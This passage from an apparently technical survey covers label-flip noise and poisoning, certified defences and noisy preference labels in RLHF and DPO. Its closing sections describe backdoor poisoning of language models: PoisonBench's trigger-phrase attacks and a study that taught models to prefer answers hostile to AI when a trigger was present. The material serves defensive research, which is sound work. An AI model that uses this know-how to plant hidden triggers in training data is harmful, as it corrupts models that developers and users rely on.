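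In 1988 Sloan described an equivalent model, in which the adversary gains control of each label with probability η and then decides whether to flip it. Diochnos presents Sloan's proof that a learner that minimises mistakes needs no more examples in this model than under symmetric noise at rate η. The proof starts with all the flips that symmetric noise would make and lets the adversary undo some of them. Each undone flip removes one mistake from the true rule's total and at most one from any other rule's, so no other rule gains on the true one. About 3,300 examples are enough to choose a rule with an error below 10%, with 95% confidence, from 1,000 rules that include the true one, when η is at most 10%.

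This result suggests assigning examples to crowd workers at random as a precaution. If 10% of workers are malicious and the rest make no mistakes, random assignment keeps the flip rate to at most 10% at every input, however the malicious workers coordinate. If workers can pick their own tasks, or users decide which emails to report as spam, an attacker can concentrate the flips and there is no such cap.

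Minimising mistakes is often computationally infeasible, however, and finding an efficient alternative took three decades. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), until shortly before its publication nobody knew an efficient algorithm that could guarantee even 49% error for linear classifiers (halfspaces) with a noise cap of 1%. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave an efficient algorithm that works for any distribution of inputs. Its error is at most η + ε, where η is the cap, and its running time is polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε.

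That error counts disagreements with the noisy labels. Write η̄ for the average flip rate. A short calculation converts the guarantee into a bound on the error against clean labels:

**clean error ≤ (η + ε − η̄) / (1 − 2η)**

If every input has a flip rate of 10%, equal to the cap, the bound is 1.25ε, which the learner can make arbitrarily small. If the adversary flips only 2% of labels on average under the same cap, the bound is about 10%. The guarantee gets worse when the adversary flips fewer labels because it compares the learner's error with the cap instead of with the best classifier's error.

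The 2020 hardness result suggests that efficient algorithms can't improve much on this for arbitrary inputs, at least if they use the data only through averages. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* instead restricts the inputs to a family of well-behaved distributions, for which an efficient algorithm can approach the best possible error. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) studies normally distributed inputs and allows the cap to equal 1/2, so some labels may carry no information. It describes learners that tolerate Massart noise as less brittle than those built for symmetric noise, because they don't need the same flip rate everywhere.

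None of these guarantees covers the filled region in the worked example, where the flip rate is 1.

### Bounded influence and trusted labels

RoLR and similar methods limit the influence of any single example, whether its label was flipped at random or deliberately, although an attacker can still choose flips that do more damage than random ones. Attackers who lack the clean labels or the skill to optimise their choice may scatter their flips. The result is then close to random noise, so corrections designed for random noise are reasonable.

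Reweighting with a trusted set can also be used against chosen flips, since it needs no flip rates. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists it, along with co-teaching, among the noisy-label techniques that researchers have adapted to poisoning. But if the flips fill a region with 0.5% of the inputs, a random trusted set of 100 examples has a 61% chance of including none from that region.

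### Searching for the flipped labels

Methods for finding label errors can also find chosen flips, but their success depends heavily on the features they use. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a backdoor attack called FLIP. The attacked network behaves almost normally until an image contains a trigger, in this case a faint wave pattern. FLIP changes 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels (3%) but none of the training images. The network classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only three percentage points.

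One simple check flags an image if its label differs from those of its nearest neighbours. Dey and Islam scored this check by the probability that it ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. In an attack that relabels dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the network trained on the flipped labels, 0.967 with features from DINOv2, which was trained without the labels, and 0.995 with features from the same kind of network trained on clean labels. Training on the flipped labels had moved the mislabelled dogs close to the cats, so their labels no longer differed from those of their neighbours.

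Filtering by the poisoned network's loss was not much better. Catching 90% of the flipped labels this way meant deleting 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack.

Dey and Islam also retrained the network after each method had deleted the same number of images, about 6% of the dataset for trucks and 5% for dogs. All three methods in the table used DINOv2 features. The "class average" check flags an image that resembles the average of another class more than the average of its own. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the retrained network put in the attacker's class.

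| Method | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 99.7 | 94.7 |
| Confident learning | 51.3 | 67.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6 | 53.6 |
| Class average | 0.2 | 25.7 |
| Training on clean labels | 0.1 | 6.1 |

Confident learning ranked dogs with flipped labels above correctly labelled examples slightly more often than the class-average check did (0.959 against 0.951), but it left far more of the attack in place. The ranking score covers the whole dataset, while deletion removes only the most suspicious few per cent of examples. Within that group, confident learning found about half as many flips as the class-average check.

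FLIP also leaves most labels in each class unchanged. It changed the labels of 1,297 trucks, about a quarter of the class, so a mislabelled truck usually still has correctly labelled neighbours. If an attacker gave every example in a region the same wrong label, the neighbours' labels would match and the check would find errors only at the region's edges.

An attacker who knows which check the defender will run can choose flips that pass it. In the dog attack, the class-average check found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour check was also harder to evade directly. At the same level of stealth, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the class-average check but only 5 that passed the neighbour check.

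## Defences designed for chosen flips

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Comparing labels with those of nearby examples can help to correct flips as well as find them. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, apply this rule to every training example:

1. Find the k other examples closest to it.
2. Calculate the share of these neighbours that have the most common label among them.
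3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label.

Paudice et al. expect attackers to flip labels far from the decision boundary, where a wrong label stands out. Their defence, described in "Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks", gives a training example the most common label among its nearest neighbours if the share of neighbours with that label is at least η. In their main experiments, η was 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always reaches that threshold, so every example takes its neighbours' majority label. An example's own label then affects only the relabelling of other examples.

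Tests of the relabelling rule used breast cancer data, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam, with 100 training examples each. The attack repeatedly flipped whichever label did the most damage, retraining a linear classifier each time. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. With relabelling, the error was close to its clean level on the cancer and spam data and slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error slightly because it changed some correct labels.

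The attack did not take the defence into account, and Paudice and colleagues leave flips that work together to future research. Such flips can make relabelling add errors, as a calculation with k = 9 shows. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, most of an example's neighbours have wrong labels only 2% of the time, so relabelling removes nine in ten errors. But if an attacker flips 60% of the labels in one region, relabelling raises the share of wrong labels there to 73%, because the majority is usually wrong.

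The rule can also wrongly relabel small groups of examples when nobody is attacking. Suppose the data include five 1s written with a long upstroke, so that they look like 7s. Each has at most four similar 1s among its nine neighbours, so the rule relabels all five as 7s. Such errors can fall mostly on unusual examples within a class even if relabelling affects the two classes about equally, as Paudice and colleagues expect.

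### Training against a simulated attacker

FLORAL, the defence that Bal and colleagues compared with the kernel correction, prepares a support vector machine for flips by simulating them during training. It repeats three steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their multipliers λᵢ, which measure how strongly each one shapes the boundary, and select the top B.
2. Flip the labels of k of these at random.
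3. Take one gradient step on the altered labels, then adjust the multipliers to satisfy the usual constraints.

On clean data, training with simulated label flips makes the classifier rely less on a few influential labels. If the data is already poisoned, some of the simulated flips undo the attacker's. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels.

The table gives final test accuracy in per cent on the artificial data and film reviews. "Relabelling" is the nearest-neighbour rule, with its threshold adjusted to the true share of flipped labels.

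| Data and share of labels flipped | No defence | Relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, none | 96.8 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| Artificial, 15% | 82.3 | 82.3 | 91.7 |
| Artificial, 25% | 71.7 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| Film reviews, none | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Film reviews, 25% | 88.9 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Film reviews, 40% | 85.8 | 70.6 | 86.4 |

Relabelling lowered the score on the film reviews by 15 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. FLORAL gained up to nine points on the artificial data but at most half a point on the reviews. All three classifiers used features from the language model RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored 77.2% on its own at 40% flips, so most of the improvement over it came from training an ordinary support vector machine on its features.

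Bal and colleagues prove that FLORAL converges to an equilibrium between the learner and a simulated attacker if it starts close enough to one and takes small steps. The proof doesn't guarantee any prediction, and they acknowledge that the defence may be less effective against other attacks. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, warn that relabelling and adversarial training often rely on heuristics, which can fail when attackers adapt to them.

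### Voting over re-flipped labels

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction can't change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training labels. It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks not yet invented.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain robustness certificates by adding more label noise. Suppose we flip each training label at random with probability q, train a classifier on the result and record its prediction for an input x. The method predicts the class with the largest share, p, of these predictions over all possible patterns of random flips.

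The random flips partly hide the attacker's. If two training sets differ in one label, either can produce any given set of labels after re-flipping, and the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q, which is 1.5 at q = 0.4. This limits how much one changed label can shift the vote, so at that q a class with more than two-thirds of the vote keeps its majority after any single flip.

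For r flips, the prediction is safe if

**r ≤ log(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q)·log((1 − q)/q))**

With q = 0.4, a 99% vote share certifies a prediction against 19 flips, and a 99.9% share certifies it against 34. To certify it against 100 flips, the losing class must receive less than about one vote in 44 million. A tighter but slower calculation certifies predictions against about twice as many flips for the same share.

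Training classifiers on sampled labels could not measure such lopsided votes, so Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier that minimises the squared loss. Its score for x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Re-flipping the labels turns this score into a sum of independent random terms, and a standard inequality bounds the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The certificate is therefore deterministic and takes little more computing time than an ordinary prediction. But the classifier must be linear, and its features cannot depend on the suspect labels.

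Certified accuracy at r flips is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and can certify against r flips. More noise reduces the effect of each of the attacker's flips but also makes the vote closer. On handwritten 1s and 7s, with 13,007 training labels, certified accuracy at 100 flips was 89.2% with noise level q = 0.3 and 71.2% with q = 0.475. At 2,000 flips, the higher noise level did better, with 63.8% compared with 40.9%.

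The guarantees were weaker on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell to 50% at 175 flips. On the film reviews, the best certified accuracy at 100 flips was 54%, barely better than guessing, although those flips were only 0.4% of the 25,000 labels.

### Voting over separate parts

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the attacker's influence by ensuring that each label affects only one of many classifiers. For label flips, the method works as follows:

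1. Learn features from all the training inputs, without using any labels.
2. Sort the inputs and deal them into k parts like a pack of cards. The labels don't affect the dealing.
3. Train one classifier on the labels in each part.
4. Predict the class that gets the most votes.

Suppose there are 250 classifiers, of which 160 vote for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. In the worst case, each flip turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which cuts the lead of 100 by two. After 49 flips the vote is 111 to 109, and "cat" still wins. After 50 it could be 110 to 110. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so "cat" wins this tie only if its number is lower than that of "dog". Classes with fewer votes than "dog" would need more flips to win.

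Unlike the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this one works with any deterministic training procedure, including deep networks. The largest possible certificate is k/2 flips, so strong guarantees need many parts, each with few labels. In the next table, the median certificate is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Data | Parts | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
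|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 flips |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 flips |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 flips |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 flips |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 flips |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 flips |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 flips |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, even though each classifier then had about 50 labelled images. The shared features make this possible. In another version, which also protects against added or deleted images, each classifier learns only from its own part. That version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.2% with 50 parts to 44.5% with 1,000.

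The shared features also make the guarantee depend on trustworthy inputs. With a specialised version for 1s and 7s, Levine and Feizi certified every correct prediction, 95.5% of the test set, against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the training labels. A guarantee this strong is plausible only if the two digits already form separate clusters, so that the labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which digit.

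Splitting works badly when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) study networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. On the citation dataset Cora-ML, dividing the labels into 281 parts left about four labels in each part to cover seven classes. Even with only 80 parts, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% without splitting. To compensate, they spread the labels in each part along the links, then add the classifier's most confident predictions as extra labels. They use only that part's own labels to do this, so a flip still affects only one vote. They report significantly better guarantees on several datasets.

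*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists other voting schemes, including bagging, which trains each classifier on a random subset and gives probabilistic guarantees.

Certificates also limit what a classifier can learn from a small group. Suppose the training set contains 100 examples of a rare kind of legitimate email, and a filter certifies its prediction for another such email against 100 label flips. The filter would make the same prediction if all 100 examples were labelled "spam", so it must have learned the answer from other emails.

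### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Voting certificates usually understate how many flips a prediction can withstand, because they are calculated as if a single flip could change any classifier's vote. An exact certificate gives the true number. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived the first one for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

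Sabanayagam and colleagues use the fact that an extremely wide network, trained with the hinge loss and a penalty, behaves like a support vector machine with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. For any set of labels, known equations describe the machine's optimal multipliers. The attacker's two-level problem, in which the learner retrains after every choice of flips, then becomes a single search over flips and multipliers that satisfy these equations. They rewrite this search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. If even the worst flips leave the score on the same side of zero, the prediction is safe.

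The search has three yes-or-no variables for each labelled example, and its running time can grow exponentially. The experiments therefore used only 10 or 20 labelled items per class. In a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, a standard graph network kept at least 86% of its test predictions when any one label was flipped, at least 56% when any two were flipped and at least 47% when any three were flipped.

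Those figures are for an attacker who must choose one set of flips for the whole test set. If the attacker can choose different flips for each prediction, four flips are enough to change any one prediction of the graph networks in this test. Yet any single set of four leaves more than 40% of the predictions unchanged. Most other certificates, including those of Rosenfeld and colleagues and Levine and Feizi, treat each prediction separately, so they can greatly understate how many predictions would stay the same under one real attack.

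Mohgaonkar and colleagues made exact certificates fast enough for CIFAR-10. With a strong enough penalty on the weights, every multiplier in the support vector machine takes its maximum value C, whatever the labels are. The score of a test input x is then proportional to

Σ yᵢ·K(xᵢ, x)

where K is the kernel and the sum runs over the training examples. Each label makes a fixed contribution, so the best attack flips the labels that most support the prediction, largest first. If the contributions are 5, 4, 3, 3, −1 and −2, the total is 12. Flipping the first label reduces it to 2, and flipping the second reduces it to −6, so the prediction survives one flip but not two.

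This is a kernel version of the rule based on class averages, which can fail on clean, separable data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say the strong penalty may not give the best accuracy but report that accuracy remains competitive. On CIFAR-10, a single classifier of this kind still had useful certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's vote over 1,000 parts can certify at most 500 flips.

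Exact certificates can also improve the voting method. Suppose ten classifiers vote 7 to 3, the leader wins ties, and changing any one vote takes 20 label flips. An attacker must change three votes, which takes 60 flips, so 59 flips cannot change the prediction. Without knowing how many flips each vote takes, the defender could certify the prediction against only two flips.

With one type of classifier on CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 label flips, while splitting it into 1,000 parts gave 173. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that splitting the data into many parts isn't necessary. However, Levine and Feizi had reached 392 with 1,000 parts, using the same features and a stricter definition of the median that also counts misclassified images.

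The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. They hold only approximately for real networks, whose outputs get closer to those of an infinitely wide network as their narrowest layer gets wider.

### Certified flips and the flips attacks need

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked undefended neural networks, choosing label flips separately for each test example. The table compares the networks' accuracy after the attack with the best certified accuracy at any noise level. Dogfish is a set of dog and fish photographs.

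| Data | Flips | Share of labels | Undefended, under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 100 | 0.8% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 500 | 3.8% | 46.7% | 74.7% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 2,000 | 15.4% | 0.7% | 63.8% |
| Dogfish | 10 | 0.6% | 29.3% | 86.7% |
| Dogfish | 25 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 80.8% |
| Dogfish | 100 | 5.6% | 0% | 51.7% |

No attack can lower the certified figures, but better attacks would lower the undefended ones, which come from attacks that Rosenfeld and colleagues call rudimentary. On Dogfish, 25 flips defeat the undefended network almost completely, while the defended classifier provably keeps four-fifths of its predictions correct. On the digits, the noise level that protects against 2,000 flips reduces certified accuracy at a single flip to only 73%. Always guessing the same digit would score about 50%.

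For larger image datasets, certificates cover only some of the known attacks. FLIP changed 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, more than any of the certificates above can cover. The certificates could apply to smaller backdoor attacks, because an image with a trigger is another test input. But a certificate is useful there only if the classifier would label the triggered image correctly after training on clean labels.

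The attack on the acoustic vehicle classifier flipped about one truck label in six, which is closer to the range that certificates cover. The median certificate for the traffic-sign data covers 176 flips, almost a fifth of an average class of around 900 examples.

### Trusted labels and control over suppliers

A small set of trusted labels can strengthen several of these defences. Paudice and colleagues used 100 trusted labels to choose the number of neighbours. When classifiers trained on separate parts of the data vote, every part can also include the trusted labels. Gosch and colleagues prove a general version of the voting guarantee in which all the classifiers share the data known to be clean. With CIFAR-10 in 1,000 parts, adding the same 100 trusted labels to each part would triple the number of labels per classifier without weakening the guarantee for a given lead in the vote.

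Trusted labels are less effective for detecting a small attack. A random set of trusted examples may include none of the affected inputs, and a single unexpected mistake would be weak evidence of an attack.

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of flips, so they are useful only if something restricts how many labels an attacker can supply. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that people who build datasets often invite outsiders to contribute, whereas computer security traditionally keeps outsiders away. In federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model, each user controls every label on their own device but only a small share of the total. Public web data can be much easier to corrupt. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a demonstration that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used datasets.

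If the defender knows who supplied each label, the voting method can guarantee a prediction against a number of malicious suppliers instead of a number of flips. The defender puts all the labels from one account in the same part, so a malicious account can change only one vote, however many labels it supplies. If the vote is 160 to 60, an attacker would need at least 50 accounts in different parts to change the prediction. This follows from the general guarantee, provided that attackers can't alter the inputs used to learn the shared features. The protection also depends on how hard it is to open fake accounts.

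## Noisy and poisoned preference labels in language-model training

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks the one they judge better. Each mark is a two-class label, and it can be wrong accidentally or deliberately.

### Preference training as logistic regression

Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score r and

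P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model that computes these scores, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and defines the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

r(y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the model assigned before preference training, and β is a constant. The reward model and DPO both minimise the logistic loss, and the margin m is now the score of the marked answer minus the score of the other.

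The preference model is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the answers appear in random order, random flips are equally likely in both directions, so the noise is symmetric and weighting the loss by label has no effect. The model has no constant term, because swapping the two answers has to reverse the prediction.

### How often raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

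Reported agreement is much higher in later datasets, partly because their makers remove disagreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for about 40,000 pairs. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the published labels and is weak evidence of how often raters agree before this filtering.

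Annotators can disagree about which answer is better without any of them making an error. Zhang and colleagues found that length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, while mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. If one person wants a short answer and another wants a long one, the pair has no single clean label. The scores from reward models trained in the usual way don't show this, because they favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

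AI raters now supply many preference labels, and they agree with each other more often than people do. On 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), two people agreed nearly 80% of the time, a person and a language model up to 90%, and two language models over 90%. If two raters make independent errors at the same rate, 80% agreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. But language models may share their errors, which raises agreement without raising accuracy. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

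In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judges compared pairs of grammar corrections, and four people then checked 100 of the pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label in 24 of 31 pairs (77.4%) if the judges had been unanimous and 11 of 19 (57.9%) if they had split two to one. The sample is small, but even the unanimous labels disagreed with the human consensus about a fifth of the time.

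The errors are also unevenly distributed across examples. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text labelling rather than preferences, found that language models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about. This suggests that the noise is instance-dependent, with high flip rates on close calls and low rates elsewhere.

### What random flips do to the scores

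Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. The labels then favor A at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The score gap that fits this rate is log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, whereas the true gap is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
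| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer still scores higher in every row, but training on noisy labels changes the model less than clean labels would. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, clean labels from the third row would make the better answer 9 times as likely as the other, while the noisy labels make it only 2.8 times as likely.

The noise shrinks large score gaps more than small ones, so a single score for each answer may not fit all its comparisons. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.90. After 20% of the labels are flipped, each of these comparisons implies a gap of about 1.05, which puts A 2.09 ahead of C. Direct comparisons of A and C imply a gap of 1.34, so no set of scores fits all three pairs.

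With a separate score for each answer, the compromise keeps the right order, but with a linear reward model it may not. A linear reward model performs logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, so random label flips can make it fail in the way that Long and Servedio describe. Their four examples could be preference pairs, and in this setting adding a constant term can't prevent the failure.

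Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, measured the effect of noisy feedback on real language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about particular behaviours, with label-flip rates from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points, and averaged the results over ten runs. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively.

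Accuracy stayed high at larger flip rates when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were farther apart. The distance between the averages was 18.3 for one behaviour and 5.1 for another, and accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50% as the flip rate rose. A smaller model separated the two kinds of statement less well for both behaviours and was less robust. Im and Li chose these datasets because they are fairly clean to begin with. They cite an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic.

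### When the order is lost

Raters who tend to err in the same direction can reverse a preference, and adding more raters with the same bias does not correct it. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one with probability 0.90, but raters mark the long one 60% of the time when the short one is better and never make the opposite mistake. They then prefer the short answer with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the fitted reward gap, short minus long, is −0.58.

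If such pairs make up a fifth of the dataset, the overall flip rate is about 11%, lower than the 20% rate of random flips that left the order unchanged. A reward model that learns this pattern will reward length, and the language model will learn to write longer answers.

Training the raters may help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked annotators to judge substance and write a reason for each choice. A language model classified 5.9% of the reasons as mentioning style and 1.4% as mentioning sycophantic qualities, such as agreeing with the user. But length can sway raters even when they don't mention it.

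### Corrected losses for preference pairs

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the unbiased corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues to preference pairs. With a single flip rate ρ, it becomes

**robust DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) − m·ρ/(1 − 2ρ)**

A common alternative is label smoothing, which treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ρ. This adds ρ·m to the logistic loss instead of subtracting a multiple of m, so the two methods push m in opposite directions. The table applies both methods to the pair with a true preference of 0.90 and 20% random flips.

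| Method | Loss | Fitted gap (true gap 2.20) | Best gap if the pair has only one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.05 | Unlimited |
| Robust DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) − m/3 | 2.20 | Unlimited |
| Label smoothing | log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.2m | 0.59 | 1.39 |

Robust DPO recovers the true gap on average, while label smoothing moves the fitted gap further from the true one. But most pairs have a single label, and a large model can fit each one separately. Smoothing helps here by stopping the model from becoming too confident in any label, whereas robust DPO pushes it harder towards each recorded label (last column).

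Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, the same factor as in classification with symmetric noise. Their guarantee on the trained model's quality assumes that the model's scores are linear in fixed features.

In a test of robust DPO, GPT-2 Large was trained on 10,000 preference pairs to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the clean labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average sentiment score after 1,000 steps was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The noise correction helped reward models too, raising the final score after RLHF from 0.78 to 0.94.

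This was a favourable test, since the flips were random and the method was given the exact flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested on HH-RLHF without adding noise. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, label smoothing by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. They chose an assumed flip rate of 10% because it gave robust DPO its best accuracy, and used the same rate for label smoothing, so the comparison somewhat favours robust DPO.

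Other methods relax the assumption that the flip rate is known and constant. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses nonconvex symmetric losses, which don't need the flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces a loss for flip rates that vary from pair to pair. However, robust methods can perform worse than standard ones when the labels are good. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO beat the robust methods on a reward-design task with no added noise.

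### Reweighting and filtering pairs

Importance reweighting also applies to preference labels. For the pair in the example, Liu and Tao's formula gives a weight of 0.90/0.74 = 1.22 to a label for the better answer and 0.10/0.26 = 0.38 to a label for the worse one. As before, the difficulty is estimating the 0.74, usually from one label.

Dr. DPO instead weights preference labels using the model's current predictions. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) describe the weights as proportional to e^(−loss) at their chosen setting. For the logistic loss, e^(−loss) equals the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. Like the small-loss methods for images, Dr. DPO therefore gives more weight to labels that are easy to fit.

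Many developers clean the data before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods by training Llama3-8B with DPO on four datasets. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained models' answers. "Vote" flags a label if most of six public reward models disagree with it, and "judge" flags it if GPT-4o does. "Complex prompts" keeps 6,000 complex prompts without checking any labels.

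| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge, remove pair | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, flip label | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Vote, remove pair | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Vote, flip label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing suspicious pairs beat flipping their labels in every comparison. If 60 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, removal eliminates the 60 errors, while flipping corrects them but creates 40 new ones. Voting also beat the single judge when both were used to remove pairs.

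These gains don't all come from removing wrong labels. Selecting complex prompts, which doesn't use the labels, improved the score by 0.7 points on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The score also comes from a reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the six used for voting.

### How little poisoned data a hidden trigger needs

Preference data often comes from crowd workers or outside suppliers, so an attacker may be able to corrupt some of it. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 language models with attacks that work only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In one attack, they altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen company or political topic. In the other, they swapped the labels on 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback so that the preferred answer was the worse one in a particular respect, such as truthfulness.

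In the 3% attack, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by between under 1 and 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion model and 54 for the 32-billion model, but in the Llama-2 family it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. This attack rewrites answers, so it is stronger than an attack that only flips labels.

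A small share of poisoned pairs is enough because the attacker controls nearly every pair that contains the trigger. The flip rate among pairs with the trigger is close to 100%, as in the filled region that importance reweighting couldn't repair.

Learning a poisoned preference doesn't always change what a model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs taught two models to prefer answers hostile to AI when a trigger was present. After training, the attack succeeded more often on new prompts than before, and the models still improved on an ordinary benchmark. However, the preference carried over only partly to the answers they generated.

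### Noise-robust losses under chosen flips

Changing a model's behaviour on all prompts takes more corrupted data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a result that the number of new pairs an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the dataset. It then analyses attackers who can only flip existing labels. If the scores are linear in fixed features, each flip shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a constant amount, β times the difference between the two answers' features. An attacker can therefore calculate this shift before training starts.

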